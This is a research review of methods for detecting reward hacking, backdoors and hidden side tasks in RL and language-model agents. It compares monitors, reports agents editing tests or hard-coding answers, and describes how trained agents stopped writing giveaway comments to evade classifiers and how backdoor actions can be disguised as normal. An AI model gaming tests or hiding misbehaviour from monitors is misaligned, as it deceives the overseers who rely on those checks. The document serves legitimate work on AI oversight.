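This is a rare comparison of two kinds of observation on the same agents with the same definition of misbehaviour. Occupancy distance did better in every simulator, though only slightly in the traffic simulator. The table doesn't separate state occupancy from state-action occupancy, so it can't show whether state visits alone would have been enough.

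The test was probably easier than detection in practice. It covered all the training runs, many of which used a penalty that kept the agent close to the reference policy. In three of the simulators, the agents also began training as copies of that policy. Many of the honest segments were therefore a small distance from the reference policy by design, and a monitor that only detected lightly trained agents would have scored well. Segments from the same run resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents would.

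The first version also shows how much an overseer could gain by stopping training at the right moment. The researchers trained agents without a penalty and picked the point in training with the highest true reward, which would require a perfect monitor. The median result was −2.24 in traffic and −78.3 in glucose, about as good as the reference policy or slightly worse, so detecting the onset of hacking can limit the damage without necessarily producing a good agent. In pandemic, the median was −9.18, better than the result with any penalty in the earlier table.

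An overseer might have an example of hacking instead of a trusted policy. For this case, Laidlaw and colleagues tested rewarding agents for being far from a known hacking policy. Rewarding distance in state-action occupancy raised the true reward above the hacking policy's in all four simulators, although the results in glucose (−93.2) and pandemic (−14.2) were still below the reference policy's. Rewarding action distance failed completely in traffic and the gridworld but gave the best results in glucose and pandemic. Its glucose result (−10.4) was better than that of an agent trained on the true reward, which is odd enough to treat with caution.

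### Improvement also looks like deviation

A good agent may have to behave very differently from a mediocre reference policy. In the pandemic environment, an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, compared with −12.26 for the reference policy. Even with the best weight, the state penalty achieved only about 16% of that improvement. In the traffic and glucose environments, the state-action penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. A much better agent can also trigger a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed distance from the reference policy.

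Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any penalty weight could favour the good policy. They used four small grids:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom pays a false bonus.
- In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut costs reward only when a supervisor is present.
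- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes rocks pay more than diamonds.

For each grid they trained three policies. The frozen policy stopped learning after practice in a safe version of the grid and served as the reference. The hacking policy continued training on the observed reward, and the good policy trained on the true reward. Let J_F, J_H and J_G be their returns under the observed reward, and let D_H and D_G be the occupancy distances of the hacking and good policies from the frozen one. The good policy comes out on top if

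J_G − λ · D_G > J_F

J_G − λ · D_G > J_H − λ · D_H

The weight must be small enough that the good policy's improvement exceeds its distance penalty, and large enough that the hacking policy's extra reward over the good policy is less than its extra penalty. For example, suppose J_F = 10, J_G = 14 and J_H = 20, with D_G = 2 and D_H = 4. The first condition requires a weight below 2 and the second a weight above 3, so no weight works. If D_H were 6 instead, any weight between 1.5 and 2 would work.

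The table gives the share of ten random seeds for which at least one weight satisfied both conditions. The researchers turned each trained agent into a probabilistic policy in two ways. The "softmax" policy takes actions with higher estimated returns more often, and the "5% random" policy takes the action with the highest estimated return, except for occasional random actions.

| Policy type | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
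|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In 9 of the 16 combinations, no weight worked for any seed. Where a weight did work for one seed, it might not have worked for the others. In Rocks and Diamonds, the switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the reward for a diamond stays at 1. A weight large enough to cancel that gain probably also cancels the smaller gain from collecting diamonds more efficiently.

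This result doesn't necessarily contradict the tomato grid experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, where agents trained with either occupancy penalty beat the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and didn't train any agent with the penalty. Such training might have found a fourth policy, better than the frozen one but not as good as the one trained on the true reward. Their grids and reference policies also differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

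The test doesn't measure detection accuracy either. In the example where no weight works, the hacking policy is twice as far from the frozen policy as the good one, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag only the hacking policy. The penalty fails only because the extra reward from hacking outweighs the extra distance. In other cases the good policy may be farther away than the hacking one, and then any distance threshold that flags the hacking policy also flags the good one. The percentages don't show how often each case occurred.

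Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that judges whether a policy change is good instead of how large it is. Their method checks new experiences with unexpected rewards. It forecasts how the agent would behave after further training with and without the experience, and scores both forecasts using the agent's current estimates of reward and future return. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the method discards it. The agent can therefore move far from its starting policy, as long as the experiences it learns from don't lower the score under its current estimates.

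On four gridworld tasks and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It requires initial training data without hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the environment that was unaffected by the bucket. A simpler method, which kept the initial reward estimates fixed and had no check, did just as well in five of the seven tasks. Both methods depend on what the agent has already learned to value. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing agent that has learned to value collecting boosts. Their check would let it circle for boosts instead of finishing the race, because its estimates would favour circling.

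## Experiments that use summaries of behaviour

Whether behavioural features expose misbehaviour depends on which features the overseer computes and, if a classifier learns to weigh them, on the labels of its training examples.

### Averages and extremes

Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, and in five cases the more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular capability level and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which was hard to predict from the trend among weaker agents. These abrupt changes led them to build the Polynomaly benchmark.

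Each of the five Polynomaly tasks contains 10 to 23 policies, most of which differ in the size of their neural network. The trusted policy that serves as the reference is a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable but not the best possible true reward. A detector runs the suspect policy for 5 episodes in the traffic simulator or 32 in the pandemic simulator. At regular steps it compares the suspect's action probabilities, P, with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same state. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

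H = ½ · Σ [√P(a) − √Q(a)]²

where the sum covers the possible actions. In the pandemic simulator, the agent can tighten, keep or loosen restrictions. If the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and the suspect gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the distance is 0.33. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of P and Q from the mixture halfway between them.

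This produces a long list of distances, which the detector has to turn into one score. It takes either their mean or their range, the gap between the largest and the smallest. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
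| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

In the pandemic task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance did well. In the bottleneck task, where a road narrows from four lanes to one, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did better than the range of the Hellinger distance. Much of the difference comes from the choice between mean and range, as the columns for the Hellinger distance show.

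A mean can hide a short, large deviation. Suppose a harmful policy has a distance of 0.8 from the trusted one on 5 days out of 200 and 0.02 on the rest, while a harmless policy has a distance of 0.05 every day. The harmful policy has the lower mean (0.04 against 0.05) but a much larger range (0.78 against 0). The range would miss a policy that drives slightly too aggressively at every step. This difference between the mean and the range may explain the pandemic result, because the larger models differed from the smaller ones mainly by imposing restrictions earlier.

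The samples are small, however. The bottleneck task has only 27 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so an AUROC of 0.889 means that the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly, and 0.741 means 20. Random ranking would get at least 20 right about 14% of the time. In the pandemic task, the range ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly. That result is harder to attribute to luck, since random ranking would do that well about 1% of the time.

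Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged policies that are problematic. In the first merging task, all three detectors had a best F-1 score of 0.824. A monitor that flags every policy would get the same score, because 7 of the 10 policies are problematic.

Every detector fell below an AUROC of 0.6 on at least one task, and an overseer without labelled examples could not have known which detector to use. Laidlaw and colleagues later used an action distance that did better in related simulators, but the test was probably easier.

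### Features of the files a coding agent leaves

With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn which features matter. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns to write a program, run the visible tests and revise its work. On some problems it could also edit the test file, which was read-only on the rest. Separate hidden tests checked whether the program was correct.

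Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as weakened tests or hard-coded answers. The researchers counted 36,661 attempts as honest without showing them to the judge, because they failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. A person checked 305 test cases with a language model's help and agreed with 97% of the labels.

Jiang and colleagues then trained classifiers on 375 problems and tested them on 315 new ones. Their main measure is the within-problem AUC, which compares shortcut attempts only with honest attempts at the same problem and then averages over problems. This prevents a classifier from scoring well just by recognising problems where shortcuts are common.

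| Input to the classifier | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of changes to the test file | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| 7 features of the program | 0.614 | 0.978 | not reported |
| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Words and word pairs in both files | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| Activations while writing | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

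The features in the first row are counts, such as the number of removed test cases. On read-only problems these counts are always zero, so the classifier does no better than chance. The 7 program features include the share of expected outputs that appear word for word in the code. They detect hard-coded answers but largely miss an agent that edits the tests. Anyone who has the original and final files can calculate all 22 features.

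Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it writes each token. The classifier in the table scores the activations at each token and averages the eight highest scores. It doesn't use a summary of behaviour and it requires access to the running model, but it works before the agent has finished. Its AUC was already 0.949 three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn.

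The 22 file features and the activations had almost the same AUC over all problems. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the file features caught 75% of shortcuts and the activations caught 92%. Combining the two caught 99%. On editable problems alone, the file features caught 93% and the activations 71%. The file features presumably caught fewer overall because the two kinds of problem need different thresholds, which an AUC calculated within each problem doesn't reflect.

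These figures probably overstate how well the features would work elsewhere. GPT-5.4 saw an automatic comparison of the original and final tests when it assigned the labels, and the 15 test-file features come from the same comparison code. The agent also had instructions to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and, on read-only problems, explicit permission to hard-code answers. Without this encouragement, the share of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% on read-only problems but stayed at about a fifth on editable ones.

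A feature that works on existing agents may stop working when developers train against it. Jiang and colleagues used several of the classifiers as penalties during reinforcement learning on read-only problems. The word-based classifier's AUC on the agent's passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and 46% of passing programs in training were again shortcuts. In the original data, 93% of the shortcuts in the read-only test set included a code comment identifying them as shortcuts, but the agent had largely stopped writing such comments. A penalty based on all 22 features still worked after 240 steps, when 1.2% of passing programs were shortcuts. When the penalty used only the 7 program features, 10.5% of passing programs were shortcuts after 120 steps.

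### Labels that hide failed attempts

A developer who wants training examples of reward hacking might collect the cases where it succeeded. Let A be 1 if the final files contain a shortcut, and let G be 1 if the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Jiang and colleagues compare two labels:

attempt label = A

success label = A · G

If an agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails, the attempt label is 1 and the success label is 0. An agent that writes a buggy program without trying to cheat also gets a success label of 0.

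The next table covers the editable problems. The first two columns of figures show how well classifiers trained on each label ranked attempts to cheat above honest work. The last column shows how well the classifiers trained on successes ranked successful cheating above everything else.

| Classifier | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
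|---|---|---|---|
| *Final files* | | | |
| 22 features | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.833 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.946 | 0.331 | 0.789 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.737 |
| *Activations* | | | |
| While writing, averages and last tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| While writing, highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| While rereading the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
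| After a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

With attempt labels, the AUCs were 0.946 to 0.991 for the final files and 0.962 to 0.998 for activations. With success labels, they were only 0.246 to 0.331 for the files and 0.133 to 0.650 for activations. At an AUC of 0.133, the classifier rates an honest attempt as more suspicious than a cheating one in about 87% of pairs, which is far worse than guessing. A developer who tested this classifier only on successful cheating would see an AUC of 0.927 and might not notice the problem.

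The number of failed attempts explains much of this. The editable training problems contain 11,003 shortcut attempts, but only 294 are labelled as successful. The other 97% are in the same class as honest work, so a classifier can learn to treat a gutted test file as evidence of honesty.

Another possible explanation is that the classifiers had seen few successful edits to tests, because 97.6% of the successes in the training data came from read-only problems. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained new classifiers on editable problems only, with 294 positive examples for each label. Classifiers trained on attempt labels had AUCs of 0.94 for activations recorded during writing and 0.99 for those recorded after the honesty question, compared with 0.44 and 0.18 for classifiers trained on success labels. Both success-trained classifiers could still separate successful shortcuts from honest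 passes (AUCs of 0.85 and 0.93), but they failed to separate failed shortcuts from honest failures correctly (0.47 and 0.16).

Removing the failed shortcuts from the training data, so that they no longer counted as honest, raised these last two figures only to 0.55 and 0.64. The classifiers apparently need failed attempts as positive examples, not just corrected negative ones.

On read-only problems, 79% of the shortcut attempts in the training data succeeded, so the two labels mostly agree. The choice of label made little difference to some classifiers on these problems, including the one that uses the highest-scoring tokens. Success labels are therefore most misleading when the agent often attempts shortcuts but rarely succeeds. An agent may behave this way early in training, and a failed attempt is a useful warning because nothing has gone wrong yet.

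### Pooling many weak signals

An overseer who sees little of each episode can sometimes compensate by observing many episodes. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, use this idea to check whether a model's developer, rather than the model, has misbehaved. Some companies promise not to train on documents that customers upload, but outsiders can't directly verify this.

Their auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, with an instruction to include an odd string of capital letters in the answer if the marker is present. The auditor then gives slightly better feedback to answers that contain the string. If the company trains on the documents along with the questions, answers and feedback, the model should become a little more likely to produce the string after seeing the marker. The auditor's score for a trained model is the average of

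log p(string | document with marker) − log p(string | same document without it)

over many new documents, with the same question and the same start of the answer in both terms. This requires a service that reveals the model's token probabilities. Without them, the auditor would have to estimate the difference by generating many responses.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies on each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without. The audit had an AUROC of 0.756 for question answering and 0.762 for meeting summaries. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 67% of the violations in question answering and 60% in meeting summaries. The 67% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 33% to 77%.

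The average score on the question-answering dataset was about 0.08, which means that the marker made the string roughly 8% more likely. A single answer is almost useless for detecting such a small change. If the difference varies between documents with a standard deviation of 1, and the documents are independent, averaging over n of them reduces the noise to 1/√n. For two otherwise identical policies, the AUROC would then be

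Φ(0.08 · √n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.52 for one document, 0.71 for 100 and 0.92 for 625. The assumed standard deviation is only an illustration, but it shows how pooling can turn a signal close to guessing into a usable one.

Pooling can't remove differences between the policies themselves. In the experiment, the detection rate stayed about the same when the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some policies had picked up a strong signal, while others were indistinguishable from policies trained without the documents. Asking more questions of a policy without the signal would only establish its absence more precisely.

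Someone inside the company would have an easier task because they could test the reward model directly. The reward model trained on the auditor's feedback preferred the string by 0.48 on the question-answering dataset, six times the shift in the final policy. The two numbers measure different things, but the researchers take the gap as a sign that reinforcement learning transfers only part of what the reward model has learned. Pooled outputs are thus a partial substitute for access to the reward model. They also require enough planted examples. The main results used canaries in 1% of the training data, and the signal nearly disappeared at 0.1%.

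### Judging a single step

An overseer who wants to stop a harmful action before it takes effect can't wait to pool evidence. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) try to identify individual steps at which a backdoored agent is following its hidden behaviour. A small patch of pixels triggers this behaviour in three Atari games, and an opponent's sequence of moves triggers it in four two-player games.

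The monitor first learns normal behaviour from 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a variance expressing how uncertain the prediction is. The prediction here is the episode's final reward, but the monitor uses only the variance as its suspicion score. In the simplest case, with one earlier observation and no noise, the variance for a new state and action is

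1 − k²

where k is the similarity between the old and new observations, from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.95 gives a variance of 0.10, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. Steps unlike anything in the normal episodes therefore get high scores.

The statistical model needs complete episodes, but during an episode the monitor has only the steps so far. It therefore joins this history to each of many endings taken from recorded normal episodes. It then calculates the variance at the current step for each resulting trajectory and averages the middle half of the results. Performance declined with fewer than 64 endings.

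The AUROC for single steps averaged 0.856 in the Atari games and 0.859 in the two-player games. Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which a simple rule switches to a separate harmful policy when the trigger appears. For these, the averages were 0.868 in the Atari games and 0.878 in the two-player games, while several methods that search for triggers or perturb the agent's input scored about 0.5. SHINE, an existing method that needs the whole episode, averaged between 0.796 and 0.826 across the same four settings. SHINE also differs from Guo and Huang's method in ways other than how much of each episode it sees.

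An AUROC of 0.86 can still mean many false alarms when the monitor judges every step. PolicyGuard caught 75% of the triggered steps in Pong under Q-Inception, a newer type of backdoor attack, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a 200-step episode with no triggered steps would produce about 20 false alarms. An overseer could wait for several suspicious steps in a row before acting, but would then lose some of the time that step-by-step monitoring is meant to save.

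The variance also measures unfamiliarity rather than harm, so an honest agent in a new situation could look suspicious. Strong random noise in the agent's observations reduced the monitor's accuracy. An attacker might also try to make harmful actions look familiar. Guo and Huang tested this in two of the two-player games by blending the harmful actions with normal ones until their variance matched that of benign steps. The agent then failed to learn the backdoor unless the attacker tampered with more than 40% of the training data. Above that level, the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger and its variance rose again.

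## Experiments with full trajectories

A language model can read an agent's whole trajectory and judge whether the agent misbehaved, so nobody has to choose features in advance. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests such monitors on agents that run machine-learning experiments, and has them name the commands that make up the hack. It argues that an overseer can judge reward hacking only from the trajectory, because it depends on how the agent obtained its reward. The exception is an impossible task, where a pass is enough to show reward hacking.

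Much of a language-model agent's trajectory is the agent's own commentary, so most experiments with these monitors test how much of the evidence of misbehaviour is in the reasoning and how much is in the actions.

### Detection without the agent's reasoning

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected trajectories from agents that work through a computer's command line. They started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the automatic check without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round on 395 promising tasks, they found 331 tasks that agents could hack. The dataset contains 3,632 hacking trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 honest trajectories in which the same models solved tasks without being told to look for hacks.

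The monitor was GPT-5.4, prompted to give a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It scored three versions of each hacking trajectory. The original version included all the agent's commentary and tool calls. For the reworded version, a language model rewrote the commentary to remove explicit mentions of hacking but left the actions unchanged. The version without reasoning contained only the tool calls and their outputs.

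| Version of the hacking trajectories | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Average suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reworded | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Without reasoning | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

Removing the reasoning lowers the AUROC by only 0.05 but almost halves the detection rate. Most hacking trajectories still score higher than most honest ones, but far fewer of them score higher than the 5% of honest trajectories that look worst.

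The original trajectories contain the instruction to hack, which the monitor could read, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a classifier using only word counts from the first two steps of the original trajectories has an AUROC of about 0.97, as high as the language model's.

The figures for the version without reasoning are also hard to interpret. The honest trajectories have an average score of 0.178 in all three comparisons, which suggests that their reasoning was never removed. An overseer who can't see reasoning wouldn't see it for honest agents either, and the monitor might then score those agents differently. The labels may also favour the monitor, because a language model assigned most of them and people checked only a sample.

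Some agents were easier to detect from their actions than others. Without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4, 0.93 for those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that the models hack in different styles, some of which show more clearly in actions. But GPT-5.4 was also the monitor, so it may just be better at detecting its own hacks.

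### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate b, the share of all trajectories that are bad, as well as on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are right = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

If 1% of trajectories are bad, 10,000 trajectories include 100 bad ones and 9,900 honest ones, so a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 495 false alarms. With the original reasoning, the monitor catches 82 of the bad trajectories, so about 14% of its 577 alarms are correct. Without reasoning, it catches 44, and about 8% of its 539 alarms are correct. The next table gives the formula's results for other base rates.

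| Share of trajectories that are bad | Original | Reworded | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 69% |
| 50% | 94% | 93% | 90% |

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 21% to 76% of runs. Misbehaviour is presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so a monitor that looks precise on such a benchmark could produce mostly false alarms there.

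A monitor can save a lot of reading even when most of its alarms are false. If 1% of 10,000 trajectories are bad, a reviewer who reads only the 577 flagged ones finds 82 of the 100 bad ones. But the overseer couldn't let such a monitor shut agents down automatically. For half the alarms to be right, a monitor that catches 82% of bad trajectories would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms to that rate, but it would also lower the detection rate.

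### A small detector trained on labelled trajectories

Using a large language model to read every trajectory is expensive, so Belenky and colleagues used a laptop to train a neural network with 14 million parameters on the *Terminal Wrench* data. They excluded the original hacking trajectories because a detector could recognise them from the instruction to hack. They also removed about a third of the reworded trajectories, in which the agent's commentary still mentioned the instruction.

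Each trajectory has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its prompt told it to. The network turns a trajectory into a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training adjusts the network so that the distance between any two points approaches

2 · (number of labels that differ) / 3

For example, a rewarded hack and an honest success by an agent with an ordinary prompt differ in two labels, so their target distance is 1.33. A simple classifier then learns which part of the sphere contains the hacks. All test trajectories came from tasks not used to train the network.

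| Monitor | Input | Test trajectories | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reworded | 442 | 0.95 | 71% |
| Small detector | Reworded | 442 | 0.97 | 91% |
| Small detector | Reworded | 690 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Small detector | Reasoning removed only for the test | 690 | 0.62 | 9% |
| Small detector | Reasoning removed for training and test | 690 | 0.76 | 23% |

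The larger test set includes 248 trajectories from agents that were instructed to hack but didn't. Belenky and colleagues left these out of the comparison with GPT-5.4, which tended to flag them because the commentary discusses the instruction.

On reworded trajectories, the small detector matches the AUROC of the language model, GPT-5.4, and has a higher detection rate. Belenky and colleagues estimate, but did not measure, that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per trajectory. However, it was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the three agents it was tested on, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. Its performance on other agents is unknown. When another model reworded the commentary in 30 hacks that the detector had caught, the detector still caught 23.

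Belenky and colleagues caution that the AUROC of 0.62 shows only that a network trained on trajectories with reasoning had learned to depend on that reasoning, not how little evidence the actions contain. They therefore trained a second network on trajectories without reasoning, which reached 0.76, and concluded that actions carry a real but weak signal.

Even this conclusion may be too strong, because a monitor's performance is only a lower bound on the evidence in its input. A larger network might find more evidence in the same actions. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.92 on actions alone, although the honest trajectories in that comparison apparently included commentary.

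Combining the two networks helped little. In a test on 500 trajectories, 167 of them hacks, the network with reasoning caught 143 hacks and the one without caught 74, only seven of which the first had missed. Flagging every trajectory that either network flagged would have caught those seven but added 43 false alarms, about six for each extra hack.

### Reasoning and actions in a training run at OpenAI

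*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports a similar comparison from a real training run at OpenAI. The agent, the company's most advanced reasoning model at the time, was learning to write code that passes tests. It discovered two shortcuts that worked in nearly all the training environments. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, which gave them labels for checking their monitors.

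Both monitors were GPT-4o with the same prompt. One received only tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received the chain of thought.

| Monitor's input | Detection rate, one shortcut | Detection rate, the other shortcut | Detection rate, both together | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

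The monitor with reasoning also raised more alarms that the text search didn't confirm. The figures imply about 28 such alarms with reasoning and 14 without for every 100 uses of the two shortcuts. Some of these alarms were probably correct, because both monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two kinds. But part of the difference in detection rates may be because the monitor with reasoning flagged things more readily in general. The paper gives neither an AUROC nor detection rates at an equal false-alarm rate, either of which would settle the question.

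The 35-percentage-point difference is close to the 38-point difference in *Terminal Wrench* between the original trajectories and those without reasoning. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies have different agents, shortcuts and false-alarm rates.

Later work mostly supports the finding that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their data through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning or all the messages. In some examples, models that looped more times gave shorter explanations with their final answers, which left less for an action monitor to read.

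*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found a smaller role for reasoning, which helped when the agent mentioned a harmful side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper's main setting still uses actions alone, because an overseer may not have access to the reasoning, and the reasoning may not reflect what the agent does. The benefit of reading the reasoning also depends on it staying legible, which is less certain for some recent models.

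### Monitors that do better with less to read

A 2026 comparison gave language-model monitors four inputs taken from the same trajectories. In honest runs, the agent had only a main task, such as a programming problem. In the other runs, it also had a harmful side task. The four inputs were:

- the agent's actions
- its reasoning
- both its actions and its reasoning
- short passages that a language model had selected from both

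In extract-and-evaluate, the method that uses selected passages, an extractor reads the full trajectory and copies out the passages that best support a suspicion. An evaluator then reads only these passages and a description of the main task, and gives the suspicion score. All four inputs come from full trajectories, so the comparison doesn't cover rewards or state counts.

The researchers tested eight combinations of monitor and environment. The environments covered personal assistance, machine-learning engineering and single-step programming problems. Extract-and-evaluate was best in seven combinations. Reading all the actions and reasoning was best in the other, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored the personal-assistance tasks. Reading only the actions was worst in five.

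The largest gain was on the programming problems, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, extract-and-evaluate raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the best other method, across five agents that reason before they answer. For side tasks that were especially hard to detect, the gain was 19.9 points. When the stronger GPT-4.1 was the evaluator, the overall gain rose to 31.5 points. This added little cost because the stronger model read only the short extracts.

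If 1% of 10,000 trajectories are bad, a gain of 16.8 points means the overseer catches about 17 more of the 100 bad ones while still raising 99 false alarms.

Detection also depended on the length of the agent's reasoning. When the monitor read only the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it caught 61.7% of the subtle side tasks with extended reasoning off and 20.0% with it on. Extended reasoning made the transcripts about ten times as long. But when the researchers used the best monitoring method for each agent, they detected side tasks more reliably in the agents with extended reasoning. The longer transcripts apparently contained more evidence, which the monitor could use only after the text was filtered.

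The experiment's transcripts suggest one cause. Agents often discussed the side task openly, and the monitor treated it as the user's request, even though its input included the user's instructions. An evaluator given only a few passages and the main task detected more often that the passages didn't match the task. On the personal-assistance tasks, however, the extractor often classified the side task as harmless and failed to copy the most suspicious passages.

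Filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models date from the first half of 2025, so a more capable monitor might gain less from it. On the other hand, the trajectories contained at most about 40,000 tokens, and agents now often produce much longer ones. The researchers don't yet recommend extract-and-evaluate for practical use.

### Comparing trajectories with one another

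A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time may have no example of normal work on that task for comparison. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether showing a monitor several trajectories together helps. The benchmark contains 517 trajectories, 249 of them benign. A language model wrote the trajectories to represent 54 types of reward hacking, and software engineers checked them.

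The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged trajectories separately and 63% when it compared several. These are macro F1 scores, though the paper calls them detection rates. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of verdicts that are right, and macro F1 averages the scores for hacking and benign cases. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on an even mix of the two, so the monitor had little success with separate trajectories. It did better on groups with a larger share of benign trajectories, presumably because the hack then stood out more.

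A language model can compare only as many trajectories as fit in its input, which in this experiment was ten. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong and colleagues compare thousands by breaking them into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details such as file names. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm places it on a two-dimensional map where similar actions are close together. At each point of the map, the program calculates

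density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

where a group might be all the trajectories of one model. Suppose a certain kind of action makes up 2% of one model's actions and almost none of the other models'. It then forms a patch with a high positive difference on the map. A person reads a few actions from the patch and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

The program can also rank actions for review. It favours actions that are in distinctive areas of the map and far from those already chosen. Zhong and colleagues measured the average rank of the first confirmed misbehaving action over ten repetitions with random halves of the data.

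| Groups compared | *Hodoscope* | Same program without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the Commit0 benchmark | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Impossible and ordinary versions of tasks | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| Models on the SWE-bench benchmark | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The full method reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with a random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only for the impossible tasks. In the other two cases, looking first at areas with many of the model's own actions was almost as quick as the full method.

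These figures measure how soon a reviewer finds an example of a problem, not what share of bad trajectories the reviewer catches. The method needs a comparison group that behaves differently, so it is less useful when all groups misbehave in the same way. It may also miss behaviour that occurs in only one or two trajectories, because too few actions would appear on the map to form a patch.

A reviewer who knows what a problem looks like can give a language-model monitor examples of it. Zhong and colleagues chose six actions from the impossible tasks and added them to a monitor's prompt, with comments on why each was misbehaviour. The original prompt already contained an instruction to look for cheating and a statement that modifying tests was unacceptable.

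| Monitor | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 36% | 44% |
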